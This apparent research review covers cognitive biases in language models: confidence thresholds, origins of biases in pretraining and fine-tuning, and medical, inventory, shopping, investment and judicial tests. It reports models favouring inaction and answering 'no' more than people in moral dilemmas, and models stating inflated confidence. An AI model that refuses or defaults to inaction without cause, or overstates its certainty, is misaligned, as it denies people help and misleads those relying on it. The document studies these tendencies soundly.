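A model's confidence can determine whether it makes a delegated decision itself, asks for more information or refers the case to a person. Suppose an insurer loses €200 on each wrong decision about a claim, and a staff member can review the claim for €20 and is always right. If the model is right with probability *p*, acting without review costs an average of (1 − *p*) · €200, which is less than €20 only if *p* is above 0.9. More generally, if an error costs *c* and a review costs *r*, acting without review is cheaper only if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*c*.

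A model that is 80% sure should not act, because the expected loss is €40. But if a €5 request for a missing document would raise its confidence to 98%, the expected total cost of asking is 5 + 0.02 · 200 = €9, which is less than the cost of a referral.

The threshold works well if confidence is accurate. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a fast decision model that is right 81.5% of the time overall. It gives 56% of its answers with confidence above 0.9, and 97.4% of those are right. If it performed the same way on 1,000 claims, the insurer would face these costs:

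| Policy | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 185 | €37,000 | €0 | €37,000 |
| Staff review everything | 0 | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Model refers claims at or below 0.9 | about 15 | €2,900 | €8,800 | €11,700 |

The same rule fails when a model is overconfident. If the model stated 98.5% confidence on every claim but was right on 83%, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on its questions, it would refer no claims to staff. The insurer would expect errors to cost €3,000 but would lose €34,000, far more than if staff had reviewed every claim.

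The remedy is to set the confidence threshold from recorded outcomes instead of taking the model's stated confidence at face value. Staff check a sample of decisions to find the stated confidence above which at least 90% are right. For GPT-4o on Sun and colleagues' questions, no such level exists, because even its fully confident answers were right only 80% of the time, so every case would go to a person.

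Inflated confidence estimates can still help decide which cases to review first. Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A referral protects the customer only if the reviewer judges the case independently, and seeing a model's answer can make people less willing to say "I don't know". One confidence threshold may not suit every kind of case, since GLiDE's calibration error was 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions.

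## Where do the biases come from, and why are some stronger than in people?

Fine-tuning brings out many of a model's biases, but pretraining has more influence on which ones appear. Omission bias and yes–no bias are the best-documented cases in which models are more biased than people, and both probably come from fine-tuning for chat. Nobody has yet shown which part of that fine-tuning is responsible.

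### Three possible causes

The most obvious source is human text, because a model that learns to predict it may also learn the errors of judgment it contains. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are pervasive in language. If text is the source, a model should be biased before any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may also add biases, because people write example answers and rate the model's replies. A bias that comes from fine-tuning should appear only afterward and change with the fine-tuning data.

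Chance also plays a part, since bias scores vary between training runs on the same data, as noted earlier.

The causes can combine. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining but may not show, from the observed bias in its answers. Fine-tuning could then reveal a bias that came from pretraining.

### Before and after fine-tuning

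Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on three human biases.

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should choose. For example, a buyer might compare a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. Adding a third phone for $400 with a rating of 50 makes people choose the $350 phone more often, although it should change nothing because the $350 phone is both cheaper and better than the third.

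The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure result. One question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The other offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, expected utility theory favours the $4,000 gamble in the first question when

0.20 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by 4 gives the condition for choosing $4,000 in the second question, 0.80 · u(4,000) > u(3,000). A cautious person may prefer the $3,000 option both times, but choosing $4,000 in the first question and $3,000 in the second violates the norm.

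Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, as in the earlier example of the nurses who smoke. The researchers compared arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, with arguments of the same form about invented things called "zint" and "thade". The score is how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when belief and logic agree than when the words are invented.

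These are the bias scores before and after fine-tuning:

| Bias | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
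| Decoy effect, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Most scores rose, though the change in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. Flan-T5 is the clear exception, with a negative score for the expensive decoy. It already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it choose that product more often.

Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B Instruct show bias even though their developers trained them on example answers alone, so examples are enough to bring out a bias. Human ratings may strengthen the bias. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 for the certainty effect, while text-davinci-003, whose training also used human ratings, scored 0.67. But OpenAI has not published how it trained either model, and they may differ in other ways.

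The low scores of the pretrained models are harder to interpret because, as with Hagendorff and colleagues' trick puzzles, a low score may mean only that a model is too weak to follow the question. For example, a model that calls every argument valid scores 0 for belief bias because its answers depend on neither belief nor logic. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on these arguments rose along with the bias.

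Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two kinds of model differently. They let the fine-tuned models write their answers, but counted the option a pretrained model gave the highest adjusted probability as its answer. When they showed pretrained Mistral a few unrelated examples of the answer format beforehand, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's. This suggests that Mistral already had the bias before fine-tuning and that the original test had missed it. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

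### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In their later experiment, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data explains the differences between models. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models whose developers had published the fine-tuning data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

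The original fine-tuning had affected the two models differently. For belief bias on valid arguments, T5's score had risen from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32. If the fine-tuning data caused this difference, swapping the data between the models should reverse it.

The researchers fine-tuned each of the two models on its own data and on the other model's data, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models. They tested each one for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

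For some biases, the random seed made a large difference. After training on Tulu-2 with three seeds, OLMo's scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The negative scores indicate a reversed bias and the positive score a human-like one, so a developer who trained only one model could have found either.

Averaging the three runs makes the effect of the swap easier to see. For belief bias on valid arguments, the mean scores were:

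| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the data barely changed this score, while changing the pretrained model reversed its sign. But T5's scores are small and close to the range the researchers treat as noise.

To compare all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They then grouped the models by pretrained model and, separately, by fine-tuning data. One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score, calculated for each model as

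s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is its average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the models in the other group. An average of 1 means two tight, distant groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
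| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The pretrained model explains the pattern better than the data does, but the grouping is loose, as models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. The data also had an effect. In a finer comparison that used scores for individual scenarios, grouping by data was significantly better than chance, though still worse than grouping by pretrained model.

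OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the text. Both models are also small and old. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may preserve more of the pretrained model's behaviour than full fine-tuning would. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting T5 models scored only 0.10 for belief bias on average, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5.

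Six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped by pretrained model (0.096) rather than by data (0.014), which partly addresses the objection to LoRA.

The two Itzhak studies can both be right, despite seeming to disagree, because they measure different things. Suppose fine-tuning on either data set moves one model's bias score from 0 to 0.4 and another's from 0 to −0.2. Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning would show that the biases came from fine-tuning, since there were none before. Swapping the data sets would show that the difference between the models came from pretraining, since the choice of data set didn't affect either score.

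### Stronger omission bias than in people

Unlike those two studies, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on the same questions, in three of its four studies. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, asking the models either to decide as a person would or to advise someone.

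In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in those nine choices. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people.

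A moral objection to using people as a means could explain some of the models' preference for inaction. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most of the 15 models it tested rejected harming some people to help others but strongly favoured helping everyone impartially. But Dolan reports that the models in Cheung and colleagues' study preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

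The models were also more altruistic when helping others meant carrying on as before. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but in 99.25% of cases on average when it didn't.

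The second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas. It confirmed the omission bias and found that most models also leaned towards answering "no". The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and found both biases again. The yes–no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, according to 404 Media.

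Dolan writes that people showed neither a strong omission bias nor a strong yes–no bias in these everyday dilemmas. If so, the models showed a bias that people mostly lacked in the same situation, rather than exaggerating a human error.

### One dilemma in both wordings

404 Media illustrates the yes–no bias with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" or as "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that answers "no" to both has given opposite advice about the same situation, because the first "no" means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

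With the first wording alone, a preference for "no" looks exactly like a preference for inaction. Asking the question both ways separates them. But staying on the call could also reflect a preference for the meeting, so the test needs a second situation in which inaction means helping. Here the person is already helping the roommate and the meeting has not started:

| Situation | Question | Always helps | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
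|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay rather than help? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate rather than go? | Yes | Yes | No |

The two questions about the call are enough to distinguish these three tendencies. The other two questions show whether a model always prefers the meeting, in which case it would stay on the call but leave the roommate. Users usually ask whether they should do something, so both biases will often lead a model to the same cautious reply.

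### Is it the word "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also reports a bias towards "no". He tested five models on legal texts, with questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" People tend to agree with statements in surveys, by an estimated 10%. Braun concludes that models instead tend to answer "no" to English questions, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

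Braun's counts do not support that conclusion well. Each wording had 3,394 English questions. A consistent model that answers "no" to the "agree" version should answer "yes" to the "disagree" version, so its "no" answers to the two should add up to 3,394. GPT-4o's total was 3,453, which is almost balanced. The other four models' totals were between 2,374 and 2,712, so they leaned towards "yes". Braun got a different result because he compared "no" answers to the "disagree" question, which mean that the clause is valid, with "void" answers to a neutral question.

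*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), a larger study of newer models, shows that the bias can have several components. In a yes–no question, a model may favour the word "no", the option printed last or the act of rejecting a proposal. Huang ran about 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues' set.

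Huang measured how much likelier a model was to choose a course when "yes" endorsed it than when "no" did. Calling this difference *d*, and measuring it once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first, gives

word effect = ½(d_yes first + d_no first)

position effect = ½(d_yes first − d_no first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, *d* was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published effects imply −0.49 with "no" first. The word effect is therefore (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70, and the position effect is (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21. The model strongly favored the word "no" and less strongly favored whichever option came last. When the answers were labeled with letters, it had no measurable preference for approving or rejecting.

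OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, its yes–no answers looked almost balanced, with *d* at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured whichever label meant approval, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In an ordinary yes–no question, a bias towards the word "no" can cancel out a bias towards approving, so the test that exposed Sonnet 4.5's bias would have missed this one.

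All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such effect. More reasoning reduced some effects but not others. The 2024 models' lean towards "no" is therefore not a fixed trait of language models. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, the decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of each course of action. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from the form of the answer rather than from an unstable moral view.

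### How a slight human preference could become a strong bias

Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the moral dilemmas, told Dolan that both biases came from training models towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human ratings is consistent with this. Neither account alone explains why the biases would be stronger in models than in people, but the usual method of training on ratings may.

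Developers first fit a reward, a number *r* for each reply, to people's choices between pairs of replies. The probability that raters prefer the first reply is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

They then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two replies and a smaller β lets the model move further.

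Suppose raters choose the cautious reply in 55 of 100 comparisons. The difference in reward is then 0.20. With β at 0.1, a model that used to give both replies equally often will give the cautious one 88% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a slight preference among raters, but none of the studies here measured what raters preferred in these dilemmas.

A comparison between one model and many people can also exaggerate the difference. Huang found that wording matters most when a model has no firm view. He describes the probability of choosing a course under the two wordings as

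p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ ± m)/s)

Here *θ* is the strength of the model's view, from −1 to 1, and *m* is the pull of the wording. The smaller *s* is, the more consistently the model chooses the option it leans towards. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, an undecided model (*θ* = 0) chooses the course in 73% of cases under one wording and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. At *θ* = 0.8, the gap is only 4 points.

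Suppose people respond to wording in the same way, but a third of them are undecided, a third are strongly in favour and a third are strongly against. Their average gap is (46 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 18 points. The undecided model looks more than twice as biased as people, though each undecided person is just as easily swayed. On a dilemma where the model has a firm view, it would look less biased than people. Using many dilemmas, as Cheung and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the model is undecided more often than people are.

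### Caution in policy advice

Status quo bias resembles omission bias, because leaving things as they are usually requires no action. The evidence for it in models is mixed. Wynes and colleagues (2026) examined policy advice with 54,888 prompts and found that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend continuing existing policy. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes an earlier study in which four chatbots answered questions about nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently proposed gradual rather than radical changes, though a gradual change still departs from the status quo.

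Malberg and colleagues' 20 models showed the reverse, averaging −0.42 for status quo bias in business decisions. OLMo's training runs differed widely, which is a reason not to read too much into any one model's score for this bias. The tasks also differ. A model asked about a real policy can draw on everything it has learned about that policy, including good arguments for keeping it, but it has much less relevant knowledge to use in a generated business decision.

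Caution about changing a policy can be correct. Suppose policy B is worth 2 million euros a year more to a city than policy A, and switching in either direction costs the equivalent of 3 million a year. An adviser would be right to tell a city that has A to keep it, and to tell an otherwise identical city that has B to keep B.

If switching is free, the same advice is wrong for the city with policy A. A fair test has to state the cost and risk of switching, then swap which policy is already in place. A count of cautious recommendations can't identify a bias without this information. When the existing policy does harm, caution lets that harm continue, and a model that ignores the harm because it results from inaction also shows omission bias.

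A moral view, such as that withdrawing help is worse than never offering it, could also justify some of the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found, but it couldn't justify a yes–no bias, because the two wordings of the question describe the same choice.

### What the experiments have not separated

The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce these biases. The content of the fine-tuning seems to matter, although the swap between OLMo and T5 had suggested that it matters less than pretraining.

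The two experiments covered different biases. The swap tested 32 biases but not omission bias or yes–no bias, so its result may not apply to those two. The swap also used only example answers, whereas Meta also trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 on human preferences. Training on preferences may change a model in ways that swapping one set of examples for another does not.

Pretraining seems to affect how prone a model is to many biases, and fine-tuning can bring them out. The two moral biases probably come at least partly from chat training, but the evidence for this comes from one family of models, and the pretrained version may again have scored low because it had more trouble answering in the required format.

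A decisive experiment would start from several pretrained models of the same size and architecture that learned from different texts. Researchers would train some copies of each model on example answers alone and others on example answers followed by ratings, using several random seeds for each method. To test whether raters cause the caution, they would use one set of ratings from people who favour cautious replies and another from people who don't. They would then give every model, including the original pretrained ones, the same moral dilemmas in both wordings, with each option in turn presented as doing nothing, along with a few examples of the answer format.

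## What happens when the model makes the decision?

A model that decides alone amplifies some human biases and corrects others. In tests that allow a comparison with people, models from 2023 and 2024 were influenced more than people by the wording of medical statistics, default options and the latest sales figures. But in a court case where sympathy for the defendant had influenced federal judges, GPT-4o made the same decisions whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic. Most of these tests used prepared written cases, which are only a rough guide to how a working system will decide.

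### Surgery or no surgery

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro clinical cases that test for ten biases. Their prompts told the models to answer as clinicians with various characteristics, so that repeated runs would resemble a survey of doctors. They compared the recommendations with rules of rational choice and with clinicians' answers in earlier research. Their abstract gives figures for four of the biases:

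| Bias | What differed between the versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Lung cancer statistics given as survival or as mortality | Surgery recommended in 75% or 12% of cases |
| Primacy effect (extra weight for what comes first) | Opening sentence about coughing up blood or about chronic lung disease | Blood clot in the lung listed as a possible diagnosis in 100% or 26% of cases |
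| Hindsight bias | Patient later died or recovered | The same emergency treatment rated inappropriate in 85% or 0% of cases |
| Base-rate neglect | Two versions of a case with a positive viral test | Allowance made for false positives in 94% or 93% of cases, no significant difference |

For framing, the norm is that the same statistics should lead to the same treatment. The norm for hindsight needs more care, because a patient's death can be evidence that the treatment was wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a treatment was inappropriate, and that patients die in 20% of cases after inappropriate treatment and in 10% after appropriate treatment. By Bayes' rule,

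P(inappropriate | death) = 0.2 · 0.2 / (0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1) ≈ 33%

and the same calculation gives 18% if the patient recovers. The reviewer should be more suspicious after a death, but should still think that the treatment was probably appropriate. The models' swing from 0% to 85% would be justified only if the outcome were much stronger evidence than in this example.

Wang and Redelmeier report that the models' biases were generally larger than those found in earlier research with practising clinicians, and that they differed between the two models. The comparison with clinicians is inexact because the clinicians took part in other studies, and because changing the characteristics of the simulated clinicians made little difference to the models' answers. The repeated runs may therefore resemble one undecided doctor more than a varied group, which can exaggerate the difference between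 the models and the clinicians.

That objection matters less when a hospital lets one model decide for all its patients, because they would face the model's full 63-point difference regardless of why it exceeds the difference among doctors.

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are both long out of date. The hindsight result in particular may not carry over to current models, because several of them showed the reverse of hindsight bias in Jhang's experiment. But Jhang asked them for a probability rather than a rating of a doctor's work.

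### Exam questions with a misleading sentence

A second medical test, BiasMedQA, measures how many fewer questions a model answers correctly when the case contains a misleading sentence. To build it, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one of seven sentences that name a wrong answer. One of these sentences states that the hospital has been using the wrong answer for the past ten years.

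GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 percentage points when the researchers added a misleading sentence. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, started at 51.8% and fell 7.7 points. GPT-3.5 started at 49.7% and fell 17.8 points. The paper's introduction reports losses of 10% to 26%, which doesn't match the average for GPT-4 or Mixtral.

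The effect also depended on what the sentence said. GPT-4 lost 14 points when told that most of its colleagues favoured the wrong answer, but only 0.2 points when told that it had previously been confident of it. The second result does not necessarily contradict Gemma's tendency to stick to its own earlier answers, because Gemma saw an answer that it had actually given, whereas GPT-4 only read a claim about its past confidence.

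The norm here is the correct exam answer, but following some of these sentences would be reasonable in a hospital. If most doctors who see certain symptoms diagnose a particular disease, that is evidence for the disease. In BiasMedQA the colleagues are always wrong, so giving their opinion any weight lowers accuracy. In a real clinic, ignoring colleagues could reduce accuracy more than listening to them would. The test also has no human participants, so it can't show whether models amplify the bias.

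About 5% of the exam questions refer to a photograph that the models didn't receive. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it needed more information, while GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 2 70B guessed every time. The exam gives credit for a lucky guess but none for asking, even though asking for the missing photograph is clearly better when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

### A simulated consultation

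*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written question with a conversation. One model plays the doctor and may exchange up to 20 messages with a simulated patient and with a program that reports test results. The doctor then gives a diagnosis, which another model compares with the correct one. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, although the paper appeared in April 2026.

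To study bias, the researchers instructed either the patient or the doctor to behave in a biased way. These are the average accuracies for cognitive biases:

| Model playing the doctor | No bias | Biased patient | Biased doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 48% | 50.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 35% | 29% |

GPT-4's larger loss, from 52% to 48%, therefore came from a patient who gave a distorted account, not from a biased doctor. The loss of 1.7 points with a biased doctor is small compared with the uncertainty. With 215 consultations and an accuracy of 52%, the standard error is √(0.52 · 0.48 / 215), or about 3.4 points. Averaging over several biases reduces this error, but not enough to make the loss convincing, because all the averages rest on the same patients.

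Telling a model to act out a bias also tests whether it follows instructions. In tests of gender bias, GPT-4 explicitly refused in 25 of 215 consultations. A small loss of accuracy may mean that GPT-4 resists bias, or only that it didn't follow the instruction. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't show that the model is free of the bias.

In AgentClinic, three physicians did the same task as the models under the same limits. They diagnosed 54% of patients correctly, compared with 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their results varied so much that the margin of error was 28.5 points. The physicians did not take part in the bias tests, so AgentClinic has no human baseline for bias.

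### Ordering too much stock

Business decisions often have a right answer that can be computed. A shop has to order a product before it knows the demand, and unsold units are worthless. Researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller of daily newspapers. If a unit costs *c* and sells for *p*, one more unit earns *p* − *c* if it sells and loses *c* if it doesn't. The best order *q* is the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal:

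(p − c) · P(demand > q) = c · P(demand ≤ q), so P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c) / p

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model for 15 rounds, and reported the demand and profit to the model after each round. The price was 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3 francs, the formula gives 0.75, so the best order is about 225. At a cost of 9 francs, it gives 0.25, so the best order is about 75.

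People order too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. Liu and colleagues compared the models with participants in an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000:

| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | Expected profit per round at a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −85 |
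| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −60 |
| Small Llama model | 148 | 158 | −24 |

The last column, which is not from the study, gives the expected profit in francs of someone who placed the average order in every round. For an order of q, this is 12 · [q − q(q − 1)/600] − 9q. Any order above 151 loses money on average, so people's bias reduced the profit, while the models' bias turned it into a loss.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4's error was 70% larger than people's, but this was true only for the low-margin product. For the high-margin product, GPT-4 came slightly closer to the best order than people did, and GPT-4o did about as well as people. Only the small Llama model was clearly worse than people for both products.

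The usual explanation of the human error is that people start from the average demand of 150 and don't adjust far enough. This fits people's orders of 177 and 134, which each lie between 150 and the best order, but not the models' low-margin orders, which are above 150 although the best order is far below it. Some other tendency must have pushed them up. The models' explanations for these orders often mention the risk of losing sales, but such explanations are weak evidence of the cause. In one round, just after seeing high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units instead of the best order of 75, saying this would "balance" profit against risk. That order has an expected loss of more than 360 francs.

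The models also chased demand, which means that they raised the order after high demand and cut it after low demand. Each round's demand was independent of the last, so the norm is to leave the order unchanged. After the largest misses, these were the shares of orders that moved towards the previous demand:

| | Low-margin rounds first | High-margin rounds first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 38% |
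| GPT-4 | 86% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% |
| Small Llama model | 69% | 75% |

Most people kept their order, while the models changed theirs in nearly every round. An order that changed at random would move towards the last demand about half the time, so frequent changes alone explain part of the difference, but they can't explain rates of 83% to 100%. The evidence is weaker after small misses, because the small Llama model moved towards demand only about 40% of the time.

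In Liu and colleagues' experiments, including the formula in the prompt seems to have removed most of the error in the larger models. Without the formula, and with demand between 1 and 300, GPT-4's orders were off by 43 units for the high-margin product and 100 for the low-margin one. With the formula, and with demand between 901 and 1,200, it ordered 13 units too few of the high-margin product and 5 too many of the low-margin one. GPT-4o was within about one unit of the best order both times. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, because they persisted when the prompt included the formula.

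The improvement wasn't universal. The small Llama model miscalculated and ordered 123 units too few of the high-margin product. In the original range of demand, GPT-4's low-margin orders moved further from the best order over the rounds, even though the prompt contained the formula. Still, one sentence of instructions almost removed the error in GPT-4o, which makes it hard to blame the architecture.

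### Negotiations and investment scores

A purchasing department might let a model agree on a price with a supplier. In Takenami and colleagues' simulated negotiations, models playing the seller had instructions to use anchoring, and their anchors influenced the models playing the buyer. Some of that influence may be reasonable, because an opening offer is a clue to the price the seller hopes to get.

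More recently, *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (September 2026), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested the effect of framing on nine OpenAI models across ten investment scenarios. The researchers sent each model 900 prompts that differed only in whether they presented the same data positively or negatively. In an example from EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), one version said a firm had kept 77% of its clients in a year and the other said it had lost 23%.

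Framing had the strongest and most consistent effect on assessments of client retention and of drawdown, an investment's fall from its highest value. Explaining framing bias in the prompt did not significantly reduce the effect. At least OpenAI's models, then, are still sensitive to wording in some financial scenarios. Because no investors answered the same questions, the study can't show whether a model would be worse than the analyst it replaces.

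A difference in scores changes a decision only if the scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose a pension fund dismisses any manager whom the model scores below 6 out of 10, and one manager scores 6.5 with the positive wording and 5.5 with the negative one. Whether the manager keeps the contract then depends on the wording. If the threshold were 4, the manager would keep it either way. The framing effect is most harmful for cases near the threshold, and an average over all cases can hide this.

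### What shopping agents buy

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by searching an online shop and placing an order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah and colleagues, tested how several leading models shop in an experimental online store. A product's position on the page greatly affected whether the agent bought it. Different models favoured different positions, and changing the interface didn't easily remove the effect.

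Shopping has no single right answer, as Allouah and colleagues note. One customer may prefer the cheapest kettle and another the quietest. But the agent's choice shouldn't depend on where a kettle appears on the page. If the same kettle is listed first at €25 and fifth at €23, an agent that buys the first one has made an error by almost any customer's standard.

Agents also reacted differently to sponsored labels than to the shop's own endorsements. An endorsement can be informative, so favouring an endorsed product isn't necessarily a bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a model's choice of product doesn't measure how much the customer benefits from it. A label that changes the model's choice may leave the customer worse off, better off or unaffected.

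An agent's behaviour can also change when the developer replaces the model with a newer version. A customer who has checked that an agent compares prices properly would have to check again after each upgrade. Sellers have a reason to rewrite their listings to suit whichever model is buying.

Allouah and colleagues reported differences between models, while *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), by Cherep and colleagues, compares models with people on the same task. A nudge changes how the options appear without changing the options themselves, for example by marking one as the default. In the task, people or models choose between options and decide how much effort to put into the decision. Some versions have a default, and others offer a suggestion before or after the choice.

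Models were far more sensitive to nudges than people were. Standard prompting methods made the models' decisions more like people's in other respects, but the models remained more sensitive to nudges.

Taking the default is sometimes the better choice, such as when comparing the options uses up 3 points but improves the result by only 2 points on average. Earlier research predicted how people respond to nudges in this task by assuming that they weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit. If a model responds much more strongly than people do, that therefore suggests it is making a mistake, but confirming this would require comparing the points that people and models earned.

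The nudge experiment is better evidence of amplification than the medical study because people and models faced the same task. Default labels often had a small effect in Jhang's experiment, which seems to conflict with the nudge result, but Jhang told the models that the labels were random. Real shops don't usually explain why a product is the default.

### A defendant who deserves sympathy

Courts have begun to use language models, mostly for support. In a survey described in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of the US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Private arbitration may go further. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

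Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o as a judge by repeating an experiment in which 31 federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetically the case file described the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. If a judge's job is to apply the law, precedent should affect the outcome but sympathy should not.

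GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, but professional judges followed precedent less and were influenced by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. It also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, but each judge read only one version of the case, so nobody knows how an individual judge would have decided another version. With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges read each one.

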